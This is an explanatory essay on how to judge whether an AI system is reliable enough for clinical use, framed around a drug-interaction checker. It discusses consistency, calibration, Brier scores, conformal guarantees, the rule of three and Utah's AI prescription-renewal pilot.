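A further experiment tested whether the models applied their mistaken ideas consistently. Each model produced an intended example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. The judgment contradicted the original intention in about 11% of cases on average. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

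One objection is that many people also fail to apply concepts they can define. I can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write fourteen lines of good iambic pentameter. If people can define a concept correctly without being able to use it, then a correct definition is not a keystone, and a model that fails to use the concept may be failing in an ordinary human way. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and they give examples. Some of the examples are persuasive, but results from people who had done the same tasks would be better evidence.

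They also tried a more demanding keystone, which required the definition plus several correct judgments about examples. This improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90% of the time would get ten independent questions all right in only 35% of attempts, so this measure can make a fairly good model look bad.

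The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results do not show clearly whether later models would do better or worse. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, contradicted itself in only 2% of cases, but it was no better than the average model at producing examples and worse than average at editing them. The study is more useful as a warning against inferring too much from a model's definition of a concept than as a measurement of any current system.

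As the researchers point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But that score doesn't show that the model will do well at a different kind of task.

The clinic can avoid some of the trouble by testing the task it cares about. The antibiotic clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, a cholesterol medicine, and the combination can cause severe muscle damage. A pharmacist who can explain this will usually notice the two names on a patient's list. A doctor could ask the system for the explanation, then enter several lists of eight medicines with the pair in different places. If the system explains the danger perfectly but misses the pair on the lists, the clinic knows the system can fail at this task, whether or not a human would ever make the same mistake.

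### From the exam to the clinic

An exam question usually contains all the facts needed to answer it. In practice, someone has to decide which facts to give the system and what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much these decisions change the results.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with common medical problems, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked each to imagine being the patient, name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), chosen at random. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

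Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

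The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their success rate with the full scenario, because people often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Many people then left the relevant condition out of their final answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the conditions people chose were correct only slightly more often.

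The models' exam scores did not show that their users would do poorly. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

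The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and participants were role-playing rather than worrying about their own symptoms. Newer models might ask better questions and give clearer advice. The researchers acknowledge that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

The clinic's doctors know more medicine than these participants did, and copying a medication list is easier than describing a headache, but the doctors could still leave out something important. Many patients do not mention herbal remedies, and St John's wort, taken for low mood, weakens several common medicines. A test question about St John's wort would name it, so the score cannot show whether the system would ask about herbal remedies if nobody mentioned them.

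The gap between test and practice is different for work that has no answer key. SWE-bench problems come with a description of the fault and tests that define success, whereas a researcher has to decide what to try and when a result is convincing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this ability. The experimenters took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and gave them to AI agents, which can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agents' work.

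The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on one approach may undervalue a different one. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer research ability from a programming score.

A score also depends on the setup in which the model was tested. On FrontierMath, the model can write and run Python programs, and it may use up to a million tokens on a problem. Once it reaches 660,000, the software forces it to submit an answer. Epoch AI publishes these settings, but someone who reads only the score could assume the model does equally well in an ordinary chat window. If the clinic's system achieved its 95% with access to an interaction database, the clinic would need to know whether the version it is buying has the same access.

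### Predicting success on new questions

An average score discards most of the information that a benchmark collects. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the discarded information can help to predict how a model will do on new questions outside the benchmark.

Researchers first wrote 18 scales to rate what each question demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other things that make a question hard. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about what one character falsely believes might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model then used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

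A model's results on the rated questions give its ability on each scale, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a new question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. An average score could not predict this, since it assigns every question the same chance of success.

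One of the scales, which Zhou and colleagues call volume, is particularly relevant to the clinic. A question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, although it requires no more mathematical ability. Similarly, a list of eight medicines contains 28 pairs. If a system has a 99% chance of judging each pair correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole list right only about 75% of the time.

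To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program for each of 15 models to estimate from a question's ratings the chance that the model would answer it correctly. They evaluated the programs with AUROC, another name for the AUC discussed earlier for the face classifier. Here it is the probability that a program gives a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Using the model's average score alone gives 0.5, the same as guessing, because every question gets the same estimate.

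| What the program had to predict | AUROC from the ratings | AUROC of a language model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings have no advantage on familiar tasks, but their accuracy falls less as the questions become less familiar. Critics of benchmarks rightly ask for this kind of evidence, because the predictions concern questthat played no part in building the program. However, an AUROC of 0.75 means the program puts a pair of questions in the wrong order a quarter of the time. It also did less well on some of the stronger models. On new benchmarks it reached 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, which reasons at length.

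Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to a shortage of very difficult questions, and they expect the scales will need extending as models improve. They also found that many benchmarks require abilities other than those their designers claimed to measure, or include too few levels of difficulty. The approach has since gained some acceptance. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, and *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions that cost less to run.

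A clinic could use such predictions to send a pharmacist the medication lists on which the AI system was most likely to fail. But the program's predictions were weakest on new benchmarks, and medication lists would be new to it. The pharmacist would also have to check some of the lists that the program marked as safe, so that the clinic could learn how often those predictions were wrong.

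## What consistency and calibration show

The clinic needs a pharmacist to mark the AI system's test answers, but its doctors don't need to know pharmacology to notice when the system contradicts itself. They can also ask the system how confident it is in each answer. Its stated confidence becomes useful once someone has compared it with how often the system was right in a sample of answers.

### Three kinds of consistency

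The simplest check is to ask the same question again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave AI agents each task five times and calculated their outcome consistency. If there are T tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, the score is:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds at a task (p = 1) scores 1 on it, and so does an agent that always fails (p = 0), because (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. An agent that succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) scores 0. One failure in five runs lowers the score to 0.36. The first version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so scores from the February 2026 preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

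The score stays the same if p and 1 − p are swapped. So for questions with two possible answers, the doctors can let p be the share of runs in which the system answers "dangerous" and calculate the score without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, they can't use the score to find out whether the system is right. They can work out a minimum number of errors when the answers are mixed. If the system answers "safe" twice and "dangerous" three times, at least two of the five answers are wrong, whereas five identical answers could all be right or all be wrong.

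A second check is to reword the question. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to write five paraphrases of each task, then divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio compares averages, so it can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a system gets the first 80 of 100 questions right in one wording and the last 80 right in another. The ratio is 1, even though the system got 40 of the questions right in only one of the two wordings. The clinic would learn more by comparing the answers one by one. It would also have to keep the meaning fixed, since "Can she take these together?" and "Can she take these together at half the dose?" may need different answers.

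The doctors can also check whether the system's answers to linked questions are compatible. Suppose its answers are that drug A completely blocks a certain liver enzyme, that only this enzyme removes drug B from the body, and that A has no effect on the level of B in the blood. At least one of these answers is false, even if the system repeats each of them word for word every time.

People fail this kind of check too. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, a 2026 paper on the assessment of neurodevelopmental disorders, human experts and language models rated people's level of functioning and decided whether to grant them disability benefits. In neither group did the ratings have a statistically significant relationship with the decisions, though one would expect people who function less well to receive benefits more often. A small study can miss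 a weak relationship, and other facts may properly influence such decisions. The models also scored much higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility (41.4 against 29.0), so a modest manner doesn't guarantee that a system's judgments are consistent.

A system that contradicts its earlier answer may also be correcting a mistake. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT one correct chemistry case and five cases with planted errors. ChatGPT found three of the errors immediately and the other two after a message claiming that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong with the results. In one of those two cases, it recognised that a unit was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on it. Six conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that a consistency test should repeat each question in a new conversation,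 because a hint or an objection gives the system a reason to change its answer.

### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one with a 60% chance of success at every task. This is true for a developer who can find out which tasks the agent fails, but the clinic may find the second agent easier to manage.

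Imagine two systems that are each right about 80% of drug pairs. One is always wrong about the same fifth of the pairs, while the other has an 80% chance of being right about any pair each time someone asks. Their outcome consistency is 1 and 0.36. If the doctors ask every question three times and take the majority answer, the first system is still right 80% of the time. The second improves to about 90%, provided that its errors on the three runs are independent:

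0.8³ + (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) = 0.896

It would reach about 99% with 11 repetitions. The doctors can improve only the less consistent system, and changes in its answers also show them which pairs are doubtful.

Repeating a question helps only if the right answer is the more probable one. Otherwise, as Mouzouni (2026) points out in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, extra samples make a wrong answer look more certain. If the system has a 30% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, the majority of three answers is right about 22% of the time, and the majority of 11 only about 8%. Consistency is therefore good evidence against random slips but weak evidence that the system hasn't learnt something false, perhaps from an outdated interaction table. A different model that learnt from the same table could repeat the mistake.

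### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio

Psychologists who study human experts have long wanted a measure that works without an answer key. As *How generalizable is good judgment* observes, there is often no agreed standard for a doctor's diagnosis, a teacher's grade or a judge's sentence. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed judging such experts by two features, whether they respond differently to different cases and whether they respond alike to similar ones. Their index, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio, is:

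CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on the same case

Consistency alone would be too easy to achieve. Someone who rates every drug pair 5 out of 10 for danger is perfectly consistent, but he gets no credit under the ratio because he doesn't distinguish between pairs.

With numerical ratings, the numerator of the ratio measures how much the average ratings of different cases differ, and the denominator measures how much repeated ratings of the same case differ. Suppose three people each rate three pairs twice, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (deadly).

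| Rater | Deadly pair | Moderate pair | Harmless pair | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 8, 10 | 4, 6 | 0, 2 | 16 |
| Guesser | 4, 8 | 3, 7 | 2, 6 | 0.25 |
| Someone who has the scale backwards | 0, 2 | 4, 6 | 8, 10 | 16 |

The pharmacist's average ratings are 9, 5 and 1. Their variance is 16, which the formula doubles to 32 because each average comes from two ratings. Dividing 32 by 2, the variance of her repeated ratings, gives a ratio of 16. The guesser's ratio is low because his averages are close together and his repeated ratings are far apart. But the third person, who rates the deadly pair as nearly harmless, scores as well as the pharmacist.

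Weiss and Shanteau call the two features necessary for expertise, but a rater can be consistent and still be wrong. Even so, the ratio has tracked human skill in some settings. In simulated air traffic control, it fell as researchers added planes, and it kept rising with training after the number of accidents had stopped falling.

People probably find it hard to distinguish many cases consistently without attending to something relevant, but a computer does not. A program that rated each pair of drugs by the length of their names would separate the cases and always give the same pair the same rating, so its inconsistency would be zero and its ratio infinite. The clinic could use a low ratio to reject a system, but a high one would not be enough to accept it.

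### Calibration and the Brier score

Stated confidence gives the clinic something to compare with the results. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence c (from 0 to 1) and the outcome y (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one):

B = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. System A states 70% confidence every time, while System B states 90% for some answers and 20% for others.

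| Answers | A's confidence | A's squared error per answer | B's confidence | B's squared error per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six right | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| One right | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| One wrong | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Two wrong | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | 0.210 | | 0.159 |

System A is perfectly calibrated on these questions, because it states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. System B is slightly miscalibrated. Its answers at 90% confidence are right six times out of seven (86%), and its answers at 20% confidence are right once out of three (33%).

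B is still more useful. The doctors could act on the seven answers that B marks 90%, accept one mistake among them, and send the other three to a pharmacist. A's figures don't help them choose which answers to send. Anyone who knows a system's average success rate can make it look well calibrated by attaching that rate to every answer.

A lacks discrimination, the ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this, as it did for the programs that predicted models' success on new questions. With ties counted as half, B's AUROC is 0.76 and A's is 0.5, the same as guessing. A developer who advertises good calibration should therefore report discrimination too.

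The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is p and the system states c, its expected penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The penalty is smallest when c equals p, so a system scores worse if it overstates or understates its confidence. Scores that treat a refusal as an error lack this property, because a wrong guess is penalized no more than a refusal. OpenAI claims that language models keep making false statements because evaluations reward guessing, according to Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*.

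A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and a refusal scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the probability p of being right is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of nine points, a system should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

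Risk analysts have tested human experts' confidence in a similar way for decades. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which has been used in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analysts know the answers or will learn them during the study. The experts give ranges with probabilities. For example, a pharmacologist might be 90% sure that the body removes half of a dose in four to nine hours.

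Each expert receives two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. In a simplified example, an expert who gives twenty 90% ranges should capture about 18 of the true values. If she captures only ten, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do so badly is about seven in a million. The other score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so experts gain little by giving ranges so wide that they can hardly miss. The analysts multiply the two scores to set each expert's weight, and they ignore experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold.

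A professional title does not guarantee statistical accuracy. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the level at which statisticians usually reject a hypothesis. In 25 of the studies, however, at least one expert met that threshold. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, higher ratings tended to go with worse measured performance.

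Weighting experts by their scores gave the best combined result in 26 of the 33 studies. The analysts calculated this on the same questions that had set the weights, which favours the method. However, the method also did better than equal weighting on questions they had held back. Practitioners of the model produced almost all of this evidence. The clinic could still copy the basic procedure by having a pharmacist choose seed questions about drug interactions, then asking the system for an answer and a confidence figure for each one.

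### Consistency and calibration in current systems

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA requires an AI agent to search the web, use files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests and can change bookings or issue refunds. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

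The table gives results for five of the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so higher is better in every column.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Least consistent | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
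| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Best calibrated | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The least accurate of the 15 agents has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, mainly because it fails so consistently. This is partly arithmetic, because an agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.44 for this agent and almost zero for one that succeeds about half the time. A consistency score therefore means little without the agent's accuracy.

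The most accurate agent's calibration is fairly good, but its confidence hardly separates its successes from its failures. It resembles System A from the worked example. A clinic that chose this agent for its accuracy and used its confidence to decide which answers to check would do little better than if it checked answers at random.

Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent releases, while consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, keeping only a model's most confident answers did no better than keeping random ones, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it did modestly better.

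A faulty answer key can distort calibration as well as accuracy, because a confident, correct answer looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Nearly every agent looked better calibrated on those 26 than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve.

Two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, are a narrow basis for conclusions about AI systems in general, and neither benchmark concerns medicine. The researchers turned off random sampling where the developer allowed it, so systems may be less consistent in ordinary use. Newer models may do better, but the main lesson for the clinic still applies. A system can have good results on accuracy, consistency and calibration even when its confidence figures don't show which answers are wrong.

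### Usual success and dependable success

Researchers who repeat a task can count success in two very different ways. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses both. One measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. The other, pass^k, requires all k runs to succeed. If a system has an 80% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, the results for three runs are:

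pass@3 = 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

pass^3 = 0.8³ = 51.2%

A programmer who can test each attempt may care about the first figure, because one working solution is enough. The clinic can't tell which attempt succeeded, so the second figure is closer to what it needs. Unlike outcome consistency, pass^k is zero for a system that always fails.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

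Medication lists show how large such a gap can be. Suppose again that the system judges each pair correctly 99% of the time and that its errors are independent. A list of 12 medicines has 66 pairs, and the system gets the whole list right about 52% of the time. The clinic would have to limit lists to seven medicines to reach 80%, and to three to reach 95%. The system could therefore be described as able to handle lists of 12 medicines or only lists of three, depending on how dependable it has to be.

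### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use a sample of checked answers to give a guarantee about new ones. In Mouzouni's version, the user asks the system each question several times and ranks the different answers by how often they appear. A person then checks the answers to a sample of the questions. The method returns a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, of containing a right one.

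Suppose a clinic wants at least a 90% chance that the answers a system returns include the right one, and a pharmacist checks the system's answers to 99 questions. The most frequent answer is right for 85 questions, and the second most frequent is right for another eight. The method requires the system to return enough answers to cover at least 90 of the 99 questions. The top two cover 93, so the system must return its two most frequent answers to each new question. If the new question and the 99 checked ones arrive in random order, the new one is equally likely to fall anywhere when all 100 are ranked by difficulty. The chance that its right answer is among the first two is therefore at least 90%.

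The guarantee holds even for a poor system, which has to return more answers to meet it. But if the only options are "safe" and "dangerous", an answer that includes both is always correct but useless. A set of two neighbouring grades of severity might still help a doctor.

Mouzouni also summarizes the result as a "reliability level", the number of questions whose most frequent answer was right divided by n + 1, where n is the number of questions checked. Here it is 85/100, or 85%. GPT-4.1 achieved 94.6% on GSM8K, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano only 66.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. He calls the level a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right. That is true on average over many samples of checked questions, but a single sample can overstate the true rate. After 85 right answers out of 99, the true rate could easily be from about 78% to 91%.

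Conformal guarantees also assume exchangeability, which means that the checked questions and the new ones were equally likely to come in any order. This is true if they were all drawn at random from the same source. People often call the methods "distribution-free" because the source can be of any kind, but it still has to stay the same after the check.

The earlier example of common and rare drug pairs violates this assumption, so a conformal guarantee based on the published test would not protect the clinic when accuracy falls from 95% on the test to 83% on its own questions. Even if the mix of common and rare pairs stayed the same, the guarantee would hold only on average across questions, so a level near 95% could hide the system's 79% accuracy on rare pairs.

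### Questions outside the tested range

Consistency and calibration can also change with the questions. Princeton University's *Agent*, a results page for GPT-5.5, gives it an overall consistency of 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other. This score also counts whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were noticeably better calibrated on GAIA than on τ-bench, where all of them were severely overconfident. Someone who had tested an agent only on GAIA would have trusted its confidence too much on the customer service tasks in τ-bench.

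Human experts show the same limits. Bookmakers and professional bridge players are well calibrated in their own fields, but an early study using Cooke's method found that experts' scores on general almanac questions did not predict their scores in their own field. Calibration is therefore better thought of as specific to a kind of question than as a general trait of a person or system.

Both indicators could mislead the clinic about new medicines. If the system has learnt nothing about a drug, it may answer "no known interaction" every time, with the same high confidence it gives to familiar pairs. The answers would be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question would not expose the problem, and good calibration on older drugs would make the confidence more persuasive.

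The clinic could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the questions its doctors actually ask. A pharmacist would mark the system's answers and compare the results with its stated confidence, separately for common pairs, rare pairs and recently approved drugs. A sample of 100 questions might include only five about recently approved drugs, and getting all five right would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 57%.

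## How long a track record must be

Five right answers about new drugs are weak evidence of a system's reliability compared with 5,000. A short calculation gives the highest error rate that a system could plausibly have despite a perfect record. It also shows why reliability is so hard to establish on the most demanding view, which accepts only measured performance in representative use.

### The case for counting results

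Part of being reliably competent is answering correctly at a high rate under the conditions of use. Counting right and wrong answers under those conditions measures that rate directly, while a benchmark score or a pharmacist's praise is evidence of reliability only with further assumptions.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this case for computers whose failure could kill people, such as those that control aircraft. An engineer can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, because a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 30-tonne one. Software can't be tested this way, because it fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee. A program that handles a difficult input may fail on one that looks easier, just as an AI system might judge a list of 12 medicines correctly and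 then miss a dangerous pair in a list of three.

Developers often point instead to their methods and their past successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this is worth if every project has the same unknown chance of success and the observer knows nothing else about that chance. After n successes in n projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If a developer's last eight systems were all reliable enough, the ninth would have a 90% chance of being reliable enough too. This estimate is probably too high, since the ninth system may differ in some way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good development method supports only modest claims about the product, so if the clinic needs a numerical error rate, someone has to measure it.

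### The rule of three

Suppose a pharmacist checks n of the system's answers and finds no mistakes. If each answer has the same chance p of being wrong, and the answers are independent, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

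p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 correct answers in a row put the 95% upper bound on a system's error rate at about 1%. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 answers cannot show that.

One mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, the error rate at which a record with at most one mistake would have a 5% chance. The table shows how many answers someone must check to bring the bound down to a given level, and how long the clinic would take to collect a perfect record if its doctors asked 20 questions a day.

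| Upper bound on the error rate | Answers needed with no mistakes | Answers needed with one mistake | Time for a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 15 working days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 150 working days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1,500 working days, or about six years |

If the pharmacist found four mistakes in 500 answers, the observed error rate would be 0.8%, but the upper bound would be about 1.8%. A clinic that wanted to be confident of an error rate below 1% would need to check more answers.

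Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the observer's prior beliefs and gives the probability of future success. For an observer who begins in what they call "complete ignorance", a system that has handled n cases without a failure has an n/(n + m) chance of handling m more without one. After 300 correct answers, the clinic would have an even chance of another 300 and only a 9% chance of another 3,000. Other evidence about the system could justify more optimistic prior beliefs, but the observer would have to defend them.

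The number of relevant cases can also be much smaller than the number of answers checked. If only one list in 100 contains a potentially fatal pair, 3,000 lists will contain only about 30 such pairs. A system that caught all 30 could still miss about one fatal pair in ten on future lists.

### Requirements that testing cannot reach

The target for critical systems on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An observer who started with no knowledge of a system's reliability would need to see a billion hours without a failure before there were even odds of another billion without one.

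In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a test would take. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and ten thousand copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

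Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing gains in reliability. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing each one helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

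According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

The clinic doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini cite a more relevant figure from British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating even that rate would take 30,000 cases without a failure.

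Testing is also easier for the clinic than for the airline. Butler and Finelli found that testing is much more practical for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly. An AI system could answer 30,000 test questions long before the clinic's doctors had asked that many. But they add that the tester must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. A pharmacist who took five minutes to check each answer would need 2,500 hours to check all 30,000.

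On the strict view, nobody can know that a system is extremely reliable until people have used it for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and recommend making sure that safety doesn't depend on extreme reliability. For example, the clinic could keep its interaction checker running beside the AI system, so that a known deadly pair of drugs would go unnoticed only if both failed.

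They also point out that surgeons fail often enough for a moderately dependable robot to reduce the risk of some operations. Similarly, a bound of 1% might satisfy the clinic if its doctors now miss 5% of dangerous combinations. Requiring measured performance therefore doesn't rule out using an imperfect system, provided that someone has also measured the performance of what it would replace.

### Utah's first 250 patients

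In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot covers about 190 drugs. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change the treatment or handle controlled substances.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), describes three phases of supervision. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them. In the third, doctors check a random sample.

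Published accounts disagree about how many cases the first phase of Utah's prescription renewal pilot requires. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the first 250 patients, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* adds that doctors will review the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

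If doctors found no mistakes in 250 independent cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. After 1,250 cases without a mistake, the bound would be 0.24%. But 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs average only 1.3 patients per drug, so their cases would provide almost no evidence about most individual drugs. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each drug class would provide much stronger evidence, because if doctors found no mistakes, the bound would be 1.2% for every class.

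Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. At that rate, 250 requests would produce 180 recommended renewals. Even if all 180 were right, the bound on the error rate would be 1.7%.

The doctors approved 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, which brought the share of all recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because it did not cover renewals the first doctor had approved.

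Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If the results came from 250 requests, neither doctor would have approved about five of the 180 recommended renewals, and the upper bound on the share of such renewals would be nearly 6%. A missing laboratory result does not necessarily harm the patient. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the office had been told of no serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements between the system and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The rate of dangerous renewals may well be tiny, but 250 cases would be too few to show that. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 mistakes a year in a service that handled 100,000 renewals annually.

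Utah has since approved a pilot with a shorter first phase. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes any of eight topical acne medicines. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 within about a week. If they find no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate will be 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.6% after all 500. The weaker evidence is easier to accept here because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

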